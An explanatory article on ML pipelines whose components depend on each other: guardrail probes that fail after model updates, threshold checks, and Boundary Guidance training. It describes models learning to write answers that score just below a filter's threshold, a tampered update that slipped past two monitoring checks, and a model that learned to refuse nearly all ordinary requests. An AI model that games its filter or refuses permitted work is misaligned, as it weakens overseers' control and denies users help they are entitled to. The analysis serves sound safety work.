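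Their paper reports engineers' observations and contains no experiments. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) measured part of the problem in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. They trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Both models in a pair averaged about 70% accuracy, but the second made new mistakes on roughly 4% to 6% of all cases (the two published measures differ slightly).

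New mistakes matter because later components may depend on the old behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues imagined a finance department that uses text-recognition software to read receipts and keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros. An update makes the software more accurate overall but more likely to read a zero as the letter "o". The software now reads the fake name as "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, so the fraudulent receipt gets through.

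### Improvements that survive retraining as losses

Retraining the correction model would solve the problem with the medical questions, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining later models is sometimes not enough. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better by its own measure but makes a later model worse, even after the team retrains the later model on the new output.

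To explain how this can happen, they split the later model's loss into parts. Let:

- L\* be the lowest loss anyone could achieve on the final task,
- L₁ be the lowest loss that any later model could achieve using the earlier model's output,
- L₂ be the lowest loss that the team's chosen type of later model could achieve using that output, and
- L₃ be the loss of the later model the team actually trained.

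Then

L₃ − L\* = (L₁ − L\*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂)

The difference L₁ − L\* is the upstream error, which grows if the earlier model's output loses information that the final task needs. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs the same way, which makes its output useless to a later model that has to identify breeds.

The downstream approximation error, L₂ − L₁, grows when the earlier model's output contains the needed information but the later model is too simple to use it. A threshold is about as simple as a later model can be. If a new classifier scored riddles about poisons in a narrow band just below ordinary conversation, its scores would be enough to identify them, but a single threshold could not flag them without also flagging ordinary conversation.

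The remaining part, L₃ − L₂, is the downstream estimation error. It grows if the new output requires more training examples than the team has.

Systems with two earlier models have a further weakness, because the best version of one model depends on the other. Suppose two filters check 1,000 harmful requests, and the system blocks a request if either filter flags it. The first filter misses 100 riddles and the second misses 60 requests in coded slang, so together they catch everything. An update teaches the first filter to catch riddles, but it now misses the same 60 coded requests as the second. The first filter has improved from 100 misses to 60, but the system now misses 60 requests instead of none. Changing the rule that combines the filters' results can't help, since both classify those 60 requests as safe.

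Wu and colleagues tested a real system of the kind found in self-driving cars. The first model compares images from two cameras and estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts from one image to the other. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can convert disparity into distance and build a three-dimensional picture. Separate models then detect cars and pedestrians in that picture.

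The original disparity model was trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. Wu and colleagues judged both by their disparity errors, and retrained the detectors after switching to the new model. The table gives results for one type of detector, using average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections.

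| Disparity model | Average disparity error | Cars | Pedestrians | Pedestrians, detector trained only on nearby ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.28 | 39.91 | 34.42 | 30.53 |
| Improved | 1.21 | 38.75 | 27.64 | 34.20 |
| Perfect disparities | 0 | 68.06 | 55.19 | 55.19 |

The new model was better on average because its error at close range fell from 1.32 to about 1.2. Beyond 20 metres, its error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2, but the average hid this upstream error. Most cars in the data were fairly far away, so the car detector received worse information on the objects it had to find.

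The loss for pedestrians had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparities had improved, but the detector also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model outperformed the old one, but its score of 34.20 was still slightly below the original system's 34.42.

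The evidence for cars is modest, since the difference was only about one point for each of two types of detector and the published tables give no margins of error. For pedestrians, only one type of detector showed the loss of nearly seven points. But perfect disparities greatly improved every detector, so the earlier model was worth improving, and the mistake was in which errors the team had chosen to reduce.

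### Replacing the model beneath a fixed threshold

A probe reads the language model's internal activations, so it depends on the model even more closely than a detector depends on a picture. In November 2026, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, tested what happens when a developer replaces the model but keeps the probe and its threshold.

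Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the unchanged probe on the next public version of the same language model. They covered 16 updates and tested two on a second dataset, which gave 18 combinations of update and dataset. For each combination, they trained the probe with five random seeds and made 1,000 different splits of the harmless prompts into one set for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

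In ten of the 18 cells, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In one, it fell by more than half, and in the other seven it stayed between those limits. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have concluded that every probe still worked.

The largest increase came with the switch from Mistral-7B, a model trained only to predict text, to the version trained to follow instructions. The following figures are for Aegis 2.0, a collection of labelled prompts.

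| Probe on Mistral-7B | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.01% | 39.6% | 0.917 |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.12% | 79.1% | 0.911 |
| After the update, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% | 0.911 |

Detection doubled, although the probe had become slightly worse at ranking. The whole gain came from flagging more of everything. By the formulas used earlier for refusals, d′ fell from 2.06 to 1.84, while the criterion c fell from 1.29 to 0.11. A company that tracked only detection could have announced that its new model made harmful requests twice as easy to catch. With the threshold moved back to a 1% false-positive rate, the probe detected 35.1%, a little less than before the update. (The two figures come from different divisions of the data, so the small difference between them is less certain than the large one.)

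Detection also rose in the other nine cells where false positives had at least doubled. A rise in false positives is at least visible, because users with harmless requests start to complain. If false positives and detection fall together, users would notice only that the filter interrupts them less. This happened on a second dataset, WildGuardMix, when Mistral's instruction-following model moved from version 0.1 to 0.2. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

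The study doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause such failures. Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine cells, and most of those involved turning a text predictor into an assistant, a bigger change than a company would normally make to a model with a working filter. In the other nine cells, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, two rates at least doubled and one fell sharply. Both increases came with a change in the text around each prompt, and neither rate doubled when Shire and Kim read the activations at a different position. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

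A smaller experiment suggests that safety training can raise a probe's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim trained copies of Mistral-7B on either general instructions or a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. They suggest that safety training moved the model's representation of harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each figure comes from one training run, but if the effect is general, making a language model safer could cause its filter to block far more harmless users.

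### Checking a threshold after an update

AUROC does not detect these failures because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. After an update, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.3. The old threshold is now 1.02 standard deviations above the mean and flags about 15% of harmless scores. If the update shifted and stretched the harmful scores in the same way, every harmful request still outranks the same harmless ones, and AUROC is unchanged.

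Shire and Kim turned this reasoning into a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, T, and runs them through the new model. With μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of their old scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ for the new ones, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

In the example, G is about 15. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

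They tested it on 156 probes at many layers of the models in the first nine cells and compared it with three alternatives. The AUROC rule raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or drops below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to detect any change in a distribution.

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
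| Counting stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Simple counting works about as well as the formula, so a developer has little reason to skip the check. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test catches slightly more failures but also flags nearly half of the sound probes, because scores can change a lot without affecting how many pass the threshold.

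If the false-positive rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold on the same stored prompts. In all nine cells where Shire and Kim tried this, it brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target (between 0.98% and 1.02% for a target of 1%). Detection then ranged from 35% to 72%. As in the Mistral example, the new threshold restores the intended false-positive rate, but detection depends on the new model's scores.

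The method works only if the stored prompts resemble real traffic and are correctly labelled. Dolly's prompts did not resemble real traffic in the experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues. With a 1% target, ten high-scoring harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless in a set of 1,000 can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim put ten such prompts into the set, the probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

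In a further experiment, a deliberately tampered update lowered detection of one harm category. The update triggered neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check, but a check that the researchers designed afterwards, using labelled harmful prompts, found the loss. A developer who already keeps labelled examples for testing each category can rerun those tests after every update.

Even with feedback removed, a change in the language model affects the probe and, through it, the threshold, so the developer must return to an earlier stage after an update.

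### Training the model with its filter in view

The alternative to tuning in strict stages is to train the components to suit each other. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in October 2025, proposed Boundary Guidance, which trains the language model to write answers that its filter can judge with confidence.

Ball and Haupt were responding to the common practice of training a language model to avoid having its answers blocked. This can teach the model to write answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Elkan's cost rule sets the threshold for calibrated scores at 0.5 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An answer that scores 0.5 leads to a mistake half the time, whether the filter blocks it or not, while one that scores 0.05 or 0.95 leads to a mistake one time in twenty. Ball and Haupt proved more generally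 that the system does worst at the threshold if blocking becomes more worthwhile as the score rises, showing the answer becomes less worthwhile, and the threshold is set where the two are equally worthwhile.

Their reward for an answer is therefore

reward = usefulness + |score − 0.5|

A separate model rates usefulness. The second term is zero for an answer at the threshold and grows as the score moves away from it in either direction, so answers that score 0.05 and 0.95 both receive 0.45.

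Ball and Haupt trained four open models this way with the guardrail Llama Guard 2, using 7,880 jailbreaks, ordinary instructions and harmful questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rated what a user would receive, on a scale of 0 to 3 for harmfulness and 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A blocked answer scored 0 for harmfulness and 1 for helpfulness.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
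| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and helpfulness hardly changed except in the smallest, where it rose. These results support taking the filter into account when training the model, but they come from one training run per model, with answers of at most 96 tokens. The results also depend on the judge. When Ball and Haupt had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate a version trained without the usefulness term, only the largest model improved on both measures. The two mid-sized models became less harmful but also less helpful, although GPT-4.1's ratings had shown no such loss.

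That version also produced a clear case of masking. Without a reward for usefulness, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Its harmfulness fell from 0.27 to 0.01, the lowest of any model, while its helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

Boundary Guidance makes the system less sensitive to the exact threshold, because fewer answers should score close to it. Moving the threshold slightly therefore does less to improve a reported figure. Moving the threshold is also less useful for repairing faults, because scores pushed away from it bunch at the extremes, as they did in the guardrails that write out their reasoning.

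The method can also make the model more dependent on its filter. The second term of the reward is as high for an openly harmful answer that the filter will block as for a plainly harmless one. Ball and Haupt rated the model and filter together, so their scores can't show whether the language model became safer or its harmful answers only became easier for the filter to catch.

A variant of the method shows how the dependence could develop. Ball and Haupt rewarded the models for giving more openly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, hoping the filter would catch them more easily. For Qwen2.5-14B, the number of blocked answers in the test rose from 33 to 305, but the filter didn't catch everything, and harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The standard version doesn't push the model towards unsafe answers, and harmfulness fell with it. Only a test with the filter off would show how much of that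 improvement comes from the model.

Faults in the filter are another risk. If the filter scores dangerous answers to riddles at 0.05, the model earns the same 0.45 for them as for harmless answers, and perhaps more for usefulness. Training could then produce more of the answers that the filter misses. Ball and Haupt acknowledged that the method may fail where a filter is confidently wrong. They used GPT-4.1 partly to catch such cases, but it can't catch a kind of harm that the test prompts never elicit.

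The quality of the filter also limits what the model can learn from it. With ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller guardrail, Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10. Replacing the filter later creates a related problem, because answers far from the old filter's threshold may be close to the new one's. Ball and Haupt left testing the effect of a replacement filter for future work.
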